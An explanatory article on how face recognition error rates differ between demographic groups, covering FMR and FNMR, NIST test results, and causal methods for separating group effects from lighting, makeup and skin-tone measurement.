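# Separating demographic effects from illumination, makeup and other covariates in face recognition fairness studies

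## How face recognition errors are measured and how they differ between groups

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and police to search mugshots. Researchers have found that it makes more mistakes for some demographic groups than for others. A demographic group here means people who share a recorded attribute such as sex, race, age band or country of birth.

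The finding does not show what causes the difference. Two groups' photographs can also differ in lighting, makeup, hairstyle, head pose and camera, and any of these may change the result of a comparison. A covariate is a measured feature of this kind, relating to the person, the image or the moment of capture. In much of the technical work on fairness in face recognition, researchers try to determine how much of a gap to attribute to covariates and how much to group membership. They use a small set of terms for errors and scores.

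### From photograph to decision

At an automated passport gate, a camera photographs the traveller, and software finds the face in the picture and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns the aligned face into a feature vector (also called a "template" or "embedding"), a long list of numbers that carries information about identity. The passport portrait goes through the same steps. A comparison function takes the two vectors and produces one number, the similarity score. If the score is at or above a chosen threshold, the gate treats the two pictures as the same person. The owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy. Grother (2026) describes this process in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates most of the world's commercial algorithms.

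Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, describe the network as a generic extractor of identity information, which the developer trains on labelled photographs of some people and the owner then uses on others. The network holds no record of this traveller, so the faces in the training set can affect how well the vectors separate two strangers from a given group.

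A face recognition system can fail before it produces any score, because the software finds no usable face in the camera's picture. This is called a failure to acquire. Failed captures are never paired with other images, so they do not count toward the two error rates defined below. If one group's captures fail twice as often, a study of scored pairs alone will miss the difference, and may even understate that group's error rates because its hardest images have been excluded.

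Face recognition tests use two kinds of image pair. A mated pair is two images of the same person, and a non-mated pair is two images of different people; many papers call these "genuine" and "impostor" pairs. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above it. Raising the threshold lowers FMR and raises FNMR. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that scores have no common scale, with one developer's running from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, and that they should not be read as probabilities of a match.

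The harm an error does depends on how the system is used. At a passport gate, a false non-match means the traveller must try again or wait for an officer, while a false match lets somebody through on another person's document. In a search for suspects or banned customers, a false match can lead to an accusation against someone who was never in the database.

### A small example

Suppose an algorithm gives scores between 0 and 1 and the operator sets the threshold at 0.47. In two groups, A and B, the scores of mated and non-mated pairs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The only difference is that two strangers from group B get a slightly higher score, on average, than two strangers from group A.

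| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, non-mated pairs | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Mean score, mated pairs | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FMR at threshold 0.47 | about 1 in 9,300 | about 1 in 1,030 |
| FNMR at threshold 0.47 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| d′, mated against non-mated | 6.0 | 5.4 |

The last row is a measure that many later studies use. It is the distance between the means of two score distributions, in units of their pooled spread:

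d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

For group A, d′ between the mated and non-mated scores is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 6.0. Each d′ value should be reported with the two distributions it compares, because d′ can also be computed between the non-mated scores of groups A and B, which gives 0.6 here.

The d′ between mated and non-mated scores falls by a tenth from group A to group B, but the false match rate rises ninefold. False matches come from the far tail of the non-mated distribution, where a small shift of the whole curve multiplies the tiny fraction of scores above the threshold. So d′ summarizes separation reasonably well but is a poor guide to how many people get wrongly matched. Two groups' scores can also differ with no practical effect if neither curve comes near the threshold, so Grother and colleagues distinguish differences in scores from differences in outcomes.

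Comparing the example's two groups at equal FMR can also mislead. Raising group B's threshold to 0.53 lowers its FMR to group A's level but raises its FNMR to 4.5%. The comparison then shows a fourfold gap in false non-matches and no gap in false matches. With the actual system's single threshold, the groups differ in false matches but not in false non-matches. Nearly all deployed systems use one threshold for everyone, since they usually can't adjust it to the person in the picture. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies ignore this.

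### Recognition is not gender classification

Public discussion of the subject often starts from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from face recognition. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. To limit variation in image quality, Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which vary less in pose and lighting than pictures from the open web. They also repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, to rule out differences between countries' photographs as the cause, and darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates.

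A gender classifier assigns a single image to one of the categories its developer built in. It does not compare two images or produce a similarity score, so it has no FMR or FNMR. Grother and colleagues note that people have nevertheless widely cited gender classification results as evidence against face recognition, and they ask anyone who reports bias to state which class of algorithm they mean. *Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, so its results gave a good reason to measure recognition errors by group but do not estimate those errors.

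### How large the gaps are

Grother and colleagues measured how error rates differ between groups in a 2019 report, NISTIR 8280. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. The false match rate (FMR) often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The false non-match rate (FNMR) varied less, often by a factor below 3, and its pattern across groups depended more on the algorithm.

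In the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, though some algorithms developed in China had low rates on East Asian faces. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and datasets, but this effect was smaller than the effect of race. Children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged people.

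NIST continues to publish tables of error rates by demographic group, and how it produces them affects what one can conclude from them. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. It measures false non-matches by comparing medium-quality photographs from airport immigration with high-quality reference portraits, at a stricter threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00001.

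The two tables use different photographs and thresholds, and they also group people differently. The worst-to-best ratio for FMR covers 50 groups (five regions, five age bands, two sexes), while the ratio for FNMR covers only regions of birth. Dividing people into more and finer groups tends to make the worst and best results more extreme. This may partly explain why the current tables show huge FMR ratios but modest FNMR ratios, although the 2019 report found the same contrast across sex, age and origin.

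For the column of the FMR table that compares women with men, NIST computes 25 female-to-male ratios, one for each combination of region and age band, and takes their geometric mean. A different age mix in each sex therefore cannot create the gap in FMR between women and men, but the method does not adjust for makeup or hairstyle.

A single algorithm's FMR can differ between demographic groups by a factor of roughly 220. In June 2026, Grother showed figures for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics had submitted in March 2023. With its threshold set for the standard overall FMR of 0.00003, the algorithm had an FMR of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

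Grother (2022) gave an older, more extreme example in *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, a presentation of NISTIR 8429, NIST's report on how to condense such differences into one number. One algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 30 for Chinese women over 65 and 1 in 30,000 for Polish men.

These contrasts change country, sex and age together, so they show the ends of the range, not the effect of any one attribute. Among men alone, the range is narrower but still wide. For an algorithm from the Russian developer NTechLab, Grother reports error rates of about 1 in 33,000 for European men, 1 in 1,000 for Nigerian men and 1 in 500 for Korean men.

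A worst-to-best ratio can also be statistically unstable, because the best group's rate may be based on a handful of false matches, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. Partly for that reason, it helps to also report the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. For the algorithm with the thousandfold range, that figure was about 43.

*NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a Biometric Update article on the draft of NISTIR 8429, reported that developers were reducing the gaps between groups, though it was hard to determine by how much. Four years later, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps remained in NIST's newest one-to-one results. But they are not a fixed property of the technology, and searches against a database show how much algorithms differ.

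In a search, the software compares one photograph with a gallery of N enrolled images. For algorithms that make N separate comparisons, the chance of falsely matching a person who is not in the gallery is 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, where FMR is the false match rate, or about N × FMR when that product is small. In slides last updated in December 2025, NIST cites one algorithm with a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and another with rates for all groups at most 3 times the rate for East European women.

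The 200-fold figure partly reflects the number of people enrolled in the gallery, which has nothing to do with anyone's face. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had more than three times as many chances of matching a lookalike. If nearly all false matches fall within a person's own sex and region, and rise in proportion to the number of people enrolled, the gap per enrolled person is closer to 60-fold. For West African women, of whom the gallery held only 10,675, the same correction increases the gap from the 19-fold that NIST reports to about 50-fold. This arithmetic is rough and fails for algorithms that do not search by separate comparisons. NIST also warns that the search figures do not carry over to other galleries.

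### What photography explains

NIST's testers distinguish false matches from false non-matches, which depend strongly on image quality. They describe two ways that poor photography alone can produce a demographic gap in false non-matches. First, too little light or too short an exposure loses detail in dark skin, and overexposure loses detail in fair skin. Second, a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people photographs them from below or above, which changes the pitch of the head. Algorithms work best on faces close to frontal, within about 5 degrees up or down in the limits that Grother shows.

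False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are very good. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and says that having too few training images of a group may be one cause of the differences.

In the 2019 report by Grother and colleagues, the ranking of groups by false non-match rate changed with the type of photograph. In mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates, and white and African American people the lowest. In border-crossing pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest rates. Grother and colleagues link the change to image quality, noting that police took the mugshots with equipment standardised to give good pictures of people of all races, while the border pictures fall short of the quality standards.

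Photography is a plausible explanation for the different results in the mugshots and the border pictures, but the two collections differ in other ways. The mugshots show people arrested in the United States and are labelled by race, while the border pictures show travellers and are labelled only by country of birth. African American men in mugshots and Ghanaian visitors at an airport are different populations. The comparison makes it very likely that photography matters, but we can't tell from it how much of the border gap better lighting would remove.

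Photography can affect false match rates, even though these rates also differ between groups in high-quality pictures. Grother shows a high score from a non-mated comparison involving an image of only 32 by 24 pixels, and error curves in which both FMR and FNMR rise as the head turns away from the camera. If one group's pictures are more often small or taken from the side, some of its excess false matches could come from image size or pose. "High quality" here means compliance with a capture standard, and two portraits can both comply even if one shows a face with makeup and a fringe and the other a bare face with cropped hair.

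Grother and colleagues examined whether the gaps between groups exist and how big they are, and the evidence on both is very strong. They state that they did not analyse cause and effect, and careful selection of pairs does not explain the gaps. In an annex to its 2019 report, NIST describes non-mated pairs matched on sex, national origin and age group, and adds that the people in them will still differ in ways unknown to the testers, such as height and hair colour.

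Photographs can differ in ways that vary with sex and ancestry. Some of these differences are confounders, which happen to accompany group membership in a given set of images, and others are mediators, through which group membership affects the error rate. When women from one region have a higher error rate than men from another, the difference may include the effects of the algorithm's difficulty with their faces, exposure, camera height, and hair across the forehead. A table of error rates by group gives only the combined effect of these factors, so it is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

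## Deciding which effect of group membership to estimate

Whether to adjust an error gap for lighting depends on why the groups' lighting differs. Researchers show this reason in a causal diagram, where an arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first would change the second. Two agencies with identical error tables may need different diagrams and therefore reach different conclusions.

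### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Suppose a licensing agency photographs applicants in several offices. One office is dim, and it happens to serve a district where most people belong to group B:

group – district → lighting → error

The plain line marks an association and the arrows mark causes. Lighting is a confounder here because dim lighting raises the error rate but does not result from membership of group B. A member of group A photographed in the same office would have an equally dim photograph. An estimate of the effect of group membership itself on the error rate should therefore exclude the effect of the lighting difference.

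Now suppose that everybody uses one office with one lamp, and that somebody set up the lamp and camera for light skin, so that dark skin comes out underexposed:

group → skin reflectance → exposure → error

Exposure is a mediator in this office, and an analyst who compares only well-exposed pictures has removed part of what group membership does there.

Something like the lamp may be common in practice. In slides on tests for the US Department of Homeland Security, Sirotin and Vemury (2021) fitted statistical models to the mated scores of 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. The measured lightness of the face stayed in 61% of the best-fitting models, and race in only 6%. They attribute the lightness effect to the way skin interacts with the camera sensor. These results show only that race adds little once lightness is in the model. Race could still make a large difference through skin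 lightness, which lies on the path from race to error.

Deciding whether to adjust for makeup is harder, because women wear it more often than men, largely due to social expectations, so the causal path is gender → makeup → error. A study of whether women fail more often at a passport gate should include makeup's effect, while a study of whether a network recognises women's bare faces less reliably than men's should remove it. Sirotin and Vemury found some evidence that changes in appearance matter. Gender was a factor in 46% of their models when the reference pictures came from earlier days, and in less than half as many when the pictures came from the same day. Those changes could include makeup and hairstyle, but the test did not separate them.

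The office may also be dim because the agency spends less in districts where group B lives. In that case, lighting is partly a consequence of how institutions treat the group, so it looks like a mediator. Health researchers face the same problem with income and education. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound a comparison between races, while position in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator. The meaning of the race effect that remains after adjustment depends on which of the two was adjusted for.

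Quality checks raise a different problem. A collider is a factor that two others both affect, and selecting images by a collider can make those two look related when they are not. Say that a fifth of each group's pictures are blurred, and that the matcher fails on 10% of blurred mated pairs and 1% of sharp ones, whoever is in them. Both groups then have an FNMR of 2.8%. The agency discards pictures with a low quality score, and both blur and dark skin lower that score:

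group → quality score ← blur → error

If only pictures that are both blurred and of dark skin fall below the cut-off, light-skinned group A keeps its blurred pictures and dark-skinned group B loses them. The measured rates become 2.8% for A and 1% for B, so the check creates a gap in B's favour where there was none. The check can also hide a gap. If the matcher does worse on group B, failing on 2.8% of its sharp pairs and 15% of its blurred ones, the check lowers B's FNMR from 5.2% to 2.8%, the same as A's, and the agency discards a fifth of B's pictures. Sirotin and Vemury list as an open question how proposed quality measures will vary with demographics.

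### Total and direct effects

The total effect of group membership is the difference that membership makes to the error rate through all paths. A direct effect is the part that remains when the analyst holds stated mediators fixed. It is direct only with respect to those mediators, so an effect estimated with photographic exposure held fixed may still operate through makeup or camera height.

Textbooks often explain the distinction between total and direct effects with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses the case in detail. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant. Judea Pearl, the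 computer scientist who developed much of the diagram method, draws one arrow directly from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. The total effect includes both, while the direct effect includes only the first, which Pearl takes to represent intentional discrimination.

There are two kinds of direct effect. A controlled direct effect is the effect of changing membership while holding the mediator at one value for everybody, as if all applicants had to choose mathematics, and there is a separate effect for each value. A natural direct effect is the effect of changing membership while leaving the mediator as it would be for a reference group. In the office with the lamp, the controlled direct effect is the difference between the groups at one fixed exposure, and the natural direct effect is the difference there would be if group B's pictures had the exposures of group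 A's.

### The same table under two stories

Standardisation means recomputing each group's error rate as if all groups had the same mix of a covariate. If e_g(x) is the error rate of group g at covariate value x, and w(x) is the share of pairs given to that value, the standardised rate is

E_g(w) = Σₓ w(x) · e_g(x)

The shares are the same for both groups and add up to 1. The formula works only if each group has enough images at every value of x with a nonzero share.

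In the following invented data, the matcher does equally well on both groups in good light and worse on group B in dim light.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FNMR in good light | 1% | 1% |
| FNMR in dim light | 5% | 8% |
| Share of images in good light | 90% | 50% |
| Crude FNMR | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| FNMR at A's lighting mix | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| FNMR at B's lighting mix | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The crude gap is 3.1 percentage points. It falls to 0.3 points when standardised to group A's lighting mix and to 1.5 points when standardised to group B's. Both standardised figures are correct, and they differ because the groups' error rates differ only in dim light, which is five times as common in B's mix as in A's.

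An analyst can also split the crude gap between the lighting mix and the groups' different error rates. Giving group A the lighting mix of group B raises A's error rate from 1.4% to 3.0%, so the mix accounts for 1.6 points when calculated with A's error rates. The other 1.5 points come from B's higher error rate in dim light, calculated with B's mix. With B's error rates, the mix instead accounts for 2.8 points and the different error rates for only 0.3. One analyst could therefore correctly report that lighting explains about half of the gap, and another that it explains 90%. The two splits differ by 1.2 points because group B has both a larger share of dim pictures and a higher error rate on them (0.4 × 3 points), so those points can't be attributed to either factor alone.

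A regression can hide this choice. VanderWeele (2016), in a guide to mediation analysis, describes a common method that fits one model without the mediator and one with it. The group coefficient in the model with the mediator is taken as the direct effect, and the drop in the coefficient from adding the mediator as the indirect effect. Evidence for Action's *Unveiling Causal Mechanisms Through Mediation Analysis* warns that this is valid only if group and mediator do not interact and nothing unmeasured affects both mediator and outcome. In the example, group and lighting do interact. With equal numbers of pairs from each group, a linear regression on group and lighting would give a direct effect of about 0.6 points, which is neither 0.3 nor 1.5. It is an average of the gap in good light (0) and the gap in dim light (3 points), with weights that depend on how many pictures of each sort the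 dataset contains.

The numbers should be interpreted differently depending on whether they come from the agency with the dim office or the one with the badly set lamp. At the agency with the lamp, "dim" describes how the face looks in the photo.

| | Dim office | Badly set lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Role of lighting | Confounder | Mediator |
| Total effect of membership | 0.3 points at A's mix, 1.5 at B's | 3.1 points |
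| Effect of membership through lighting | None | 2.8 points at B's error rates, 1.6 at A's |
| Controlled direct effect | Same as the total effect at each light level | 0 in good light, 3 points in dim light |

In both columns, adjusting for lighting with group A's mix removes most of the gap. If the dim office explains the gap, this result is good evidence that group membership matters little at that mix, but if the lamp explains it, the result shows how membership leads to errors. Deciding between these explanations requires inspecting the offices. If the same camera in the same room exposes members of both groups equally well, the lamp explanation is probably wrong.

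Real collections probably contain some of each. Dark skin loses detail when it is underexposed, and photographs from different countries may differ in their cameras and lighting, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) notes.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Some statisticians would object to the phrase "effect of group membership". Paul Holland wrote in 1986 that "an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment," because a person whose race or sex changed would no longer be the same unit. On this view, a statement about the effect of race can only describe an association. Pearl complains in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that the slogan for this view, "no causation without manipulation", has become a dogma in some fields against calling sex or race a cause.

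It is not a serious obstacle that nobody can carry out the manipulation. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet it is clear what that experiment would look like. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger makes this point but thinks race has a different problem. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger (2021) says that one has to be able to reason about variation in race independently of variation in the person's other properties. There may also be too many possible interventions. Changing someone's appearance, changing how an employer sees them and changing the society they grew up in are different experiments with different results.

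A common solution is to consider a hypothetical change in something other than race. Writing about health in 2014, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed that a race coefficient adjusted for socioeconomic status could be read as the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same socioeconomic distribution. In the lighting example, giving group B the lighting mix of group A would cut B's FNMR from 4.5% to 1.7% and the gap from 3.1 points to 0.3. That prediction is the same for the office and the lamp, provided that the extra errors are caused by dim light and not by something that occurs with it, such as an old camera in the same room. Some epidemiologists ask that every observational study name the ideal randomised trial it imitates, according to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*. Here, an agency could run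 that trial by assigning applicants to lamps at random.

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a set of separable elements, some of which researchers can change. They recommend two designs, one that exposes a decision-maker to a racial cue and one that uses variation in a single element within one group. A face recognition study using the second design would compare lighter- and darker-skinned people of the same recorded race. The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin instead treat perceived race as the cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge this view, which they describe as predominant in causal inference.

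The more radical critics deny that race can be split into separate components. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, starts from the view that centuries of slavery, segregation and immigration law made racial categories what they are. On this view, skin colour is a sign of race, and changing it on an "otherwise identical" person does not isolate race, because race also shapes how others read that person's remaining traits. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes and condemns an act. A measured effect therefore cannot establish discrimination without an account of what the category is and a moral theory of what is fair given that category.

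Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turn this into an objection to the diagrams. The method assumes modularity, which means that any one causal path can be altered without changing the others. They argue that it is confused to ask what effect being Catholic would have with belief in the resurrection held fixed, since such beliefs partly constitute Catholicism. Similarly, they argue that part of what sex means socially is that more men than women apply to mathematics departments. Someone who asks how sex would affect admissions if men and women applied equally is therefore asking about a different society, where sex would mean something else. They raise the same objection to questions about race under equal socioeconomic distributions, the kind of question that VanderWeele and Robinson considered answerable.

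Weinberger replies that Kohler-Hausmann conflates what makes discrimination wrong with how to detect it. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society where Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Putting a cape on a commoner would not explain the hierarchy, but Weinberger thinks it would be a good test of whether people defer to Royals. Studies that send employers CVs that differ only in the name work the same way. The name signals race, and researchers change that signal without changing the applicant's race.

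*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) answers the modularity objection by putting race and its constituents in separate models at different levels of detail. It gives the analogy of a bird trained to peck at anything red. An object cannot be made red without being made a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet, but red is still a cause of the pecking because every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same result. Race can likewise be a cause if the different changes to its constituents that would amount to a change of race all have much the same effect on the outcome.

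Race probably fails this last condition, because a racial label covers skin lightness, face shape, hair and more, and there is little reason to expect a matcher to respond equally to all of them. In Sirotin and Vemury's tests, lightness predicted mated scores much better than race did. "The effect of race on FNMR" is therefore ambiguous, and where researchers can measure a narrower effect that avoids this ambiguity, such as the effect of skin lightness under a particular camera, they should report that instead.

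The signal argument applies less well to face recognition. An employer infers race from a name and reacts to that race, but a matching network need not infer race at all. Without further evidence, darkening the skin in a photograph therefore shows only how the network handles dark skin.

Modularity also gives a rough way to sort covariates. An agency can replace a lamp without changing what it is to belong to group B, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has little force against adjusting for lighting. It has far more force against a study that adjusts for skin tone and calls the remainder the effect of race. Makeup is an intermediate case, because people can take it off for a photograph, but the expectation that women wear it is part of gender. Weinberger grants Kohler-Hausmann's point that sending a man and a woman to a job interview in the same dress is a bad test of sex discrimination,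 since only the man would be breaking a norm. A comparison of bare faces may have a milder form of this problem. If most women in the training photographs wore makeup and most men did not, a bare face is a typical input for men but an unusual one for women.

### Whether an explained gap is still unfair, and for whom

If exposure explained the whole gap between groups, equally good photographs would give equal error rates. Sirotin and Vemury put the question as "Algorithm bias or image quality difference?" Keeping the two apart is useful in practice, because developers could otherwise spend a year retraining a network when the agency needed better lighting. It also seems wrong to blame a developer for a camera that somebody else installed. Makeup gives another reason to separate the causes, since travellers choose whether to wear it and can be asked to look roughly as they do in their passport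 photos.

The argument against adjusting for covariates starts from the traveller, who is rejected whether or not a covariate explains the error. If a camera set up for light skin produces the errors, the group is at a disadvantage because of a trait that most people use to define it, and adjusting for exposure removes that disadvantage from the estimate. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) criticises studies of police violence on similar grounds, for seeking an effect of race beyond the disparities in housing, education and health that already separate the groups. The argument also applies to makeup, which is not simply a choice when employers and acquaintances expect women to wear it.

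Analysts can try to satisfy both sides by estimating path-specific effects, which count some paths from membership to error as fair and others as unfair. But as Phenomenal World (2019) makes clear, someone has to decide which paths are fair, and data can't settle that. On lighting, the critics seem to have the better argument. Finding that a gap arises through exposure shows where to repair the system, but doesn't excuse leaving it unrepaired. The practical argument is right about who should do the repairs, and the different parties need different estimates to do them.

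A developer can use the controlled direct effects, which are no gap in good light and a 3-point gap in dim light. They show that the network itself handles dim pictures of group B worse than dim pictures of group A. The developer is responsible for that weakness even if the agency is responsible for every dim picture. A single adjusted figure of 0.3 points would make it easy to miss.

An operator should begin with the crude rates at its own site, because those are the errors its customers experience, and then estimate the effect of each available repair. Giving group B the lighting of group A would remove 2.8 of the 3.1 points. An algorithm that handled B's dim pictures as accurately as A's dim pictures would remove 1.5 points. Giving group A the lighting of group B would also cut the gap, to 1.5 points, without making anyone better off, so the operator has to watch the rates as well as the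 difference between them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly distinguishes absolute gaps from ratios, because a ratio can stay constant while errors become rare for everyone. The operator is also responsible for the quality of its photographs. When the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, it listed the failure to enforce image-quality standards among the company's faults.

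Adjusted estimates are of little use to a person arrested after a false match. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after a search with a poor surveillance image in which a shadow obscured the face. The relevant figure in such a case is the false match rate for people like the suspect, with images that poor and at the threshold the police used, rather than a rate standardised to good lighting.

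A claim of discrimination would depend instead on whether the system would have picked out the same person had their race been different. Mossé and colleagues quote a 2020 employment case in which the US Supreme Court described such a test: change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Group rates give only a partial answer. If one group's false match rate is ten times another's, nine in ten of its false matches are in excess of the number expected at the other group's rate, but nobody can tell which ones.

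## Measuring groups, skin tone, lighting and makeup

Analysts need data on lighting and makeup to control for them, but most face image datasets don't include such data, so researchers estimate the missing values from the photographs. Errors in these estimates make results less precise and can also create an apparent gap between groups where none exists.

### Demographic labels

Race labels come from several sources. Mugshot collections may take them from driving licences, on which people report their own race. *The CHROMA FIT Dataset* (Pangelinan, 2024) gives the example of MORPH, a set of mugshot-style photographs used in much of this research. Other datasets use labels assigned by crowdworkers or a classifier. Border records usually give only a country of birth.

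Self-report suits questions about how a socially recognised group fares. But social categories change over time, differ between regions and may not cover the variation in people's faces, as Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*. Two datasets that share the label "Black" can therefore contain quite different faces.

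Country of birth is easy to verify but only a proxy for race. According to Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, NIST's 2019 report used only countries where one race or ethnicity dominates. This makes the proxy more accurate, but it leaves out people from mixed countries and counts members of minorities as part of the majority.

Classifier labels take the least work to produce but are the least reliable. The worst classifier in *Gender Shades* would label many darker-skinned women as men. A classifier may also use long hair or lipstick as a cue. The people it labels as women will then wear more makeup than women in general, so a study of whether makeup explains face recognition errors on women would start from a group partly defined by makeup. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality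 Measures*, averaged a classifier's predictions over all pictures of each person, which removes occasional errors but not consistent ones.

Random errors in group labels usually shrink the measured gap between groups. If two groups are equally large and 10% of each carry the other's label, the measured gap in FNMR is 80% of the true one. The errors also affect FMR, because both people in a non-mated pair need the right label. Only 81% of the pairs labelled as two members of group B really are. Most of the others are cross-group pairs, which seldom match, so B's measured FMR is nearly a fifth too low.

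### Scales for skin tone

Skin tone is a narrower category than race and closer to what a camera responds to. The most common scale in the literature is the Fitzpatrick skin type, which dermatologists introduced in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet therapy for white patients. They added two darker types to the original four in 1988. The scale classifies skin by how easily it burns and tans, which is related to colour but not the same. Matias, Costa and colleagues (2026) also object that six types do not represent the visible range well (*Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark for Skin Tone Classification in the Wild*).

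The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone scale that raters compare with a face by eye, and Google released it with example photographs for training them. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) compared the scale with readings from a colorimeter, a hand-held device that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps and measures the reflected colour. The comparison used L*, the lightness coordinate of the CIELAB colour system, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The faces of more than 1,000 volunteers ranged from 23 to 66, while the Monk tones run from 15 to 94. The lightest and darkest tones therefore match nobody in the sample, which leaves a rater fewer than ten usable categories.

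A newer colorimetric scale has ten classes, each with a published centre in CIELAB. In *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability*, Busch, Kibler and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour on each participant's forehead and both cheeks, averaged the readings and assigned the class with the nearest centre. This removes human judgement from the labelling but requires the person to be present. For existing datasets, Kabbani and colleagues found no automatic method they trusted, so they labelled 902 people on the Monk scale by hand.

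### How far the measures agree

Howard and colleagues ran the best test of these measures against each other, at a Maryland test facility affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They held a colorimeter to both cheekbones of 345 volunteers (181 identified as Black or African American and 164 as White). Nine commercial camera systems photographed everyone on the same day, and the facility also had pictures of them from the previous one to five years. A trained operator took another portrait of each volunteer with a single webcam against a neutral grey background.

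Across the camera systems and days, lightness measured from the photographs correlated at only 0.45 with the colorimeter readings. A typical person's lightest and darkest readings from the photographs differed by almost 40 units, three times the 13-unit difference between the averages of the two racial groups. All the photographs were taken in one room with standard office lighting, so measurements from web photographs are unlikely to be more accurate.

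Controlling for capture conditions raised the correlation a great deal. It was 0.78 for pictures taken on one day, after subtracting each camera's average, and 0.92 for the webcam portraits, after correcting for the lightness of the grey background. Most of the error came from differences between cameras.

Howard and colleagues also asked the volunteers to choose their Fitzpatrick type from six descriptions of how skin reacts to sun. Their answers had a rank correlation of 0.51 with measured lightness, compared with 0.68 for self-reported race. Within each racial group, the correlation for Fitzpatrick type fell to 0.23. In a linear model, Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in lightness and race alone explained 72%. Fitzpatrick type is of little use here because it predicts skin tone less well than a race label with two categories, although race would probably do worse in a sample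 with more than two groups.

In many computer vision studies, raters assign one of six skin types by looking at a photograph, without asking the subjects how easily they sunburn. Howard and colleagues argue that such a rating is not a Fitzpatrick type. The rating includes errors from both the photograph and the rater.

### Why a photograph mixes skin with light

Pixel brightness depends roughly on the share of light the skin reflects multiplied by the light falling on it and by the camera's exposure, so brightness alone is not enough to separate the three. For an idealised camera, L* = 116·Y^(1/3) − 16, where Y is the recorded brightness as a share of white. Skin with an L* of 40 has a Y of about 0.11. Doubling the light raises L* to about 55, and halving it lowers L* to about 28, so a modest exposure error can shift L* by more than the 13-unit difference between the groups in Maryland.

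Busch and colleagues deliberately varied the exposure when they photographed 80 people with studio flash, using five levels from a quarter of the correct amount of light to four times the correct amount. Software that estimates skin tone class from a picture often gave a class far from the one measured with a colorimeter, especially when the picture was over- or underexposed. They think this is probably because the software isolates the skin without considering the brightness of the whole image. The dataset includes only 19 women, none of them in the two darkest classes, so an analyst could easily confuse the effects of skin tone and sex.

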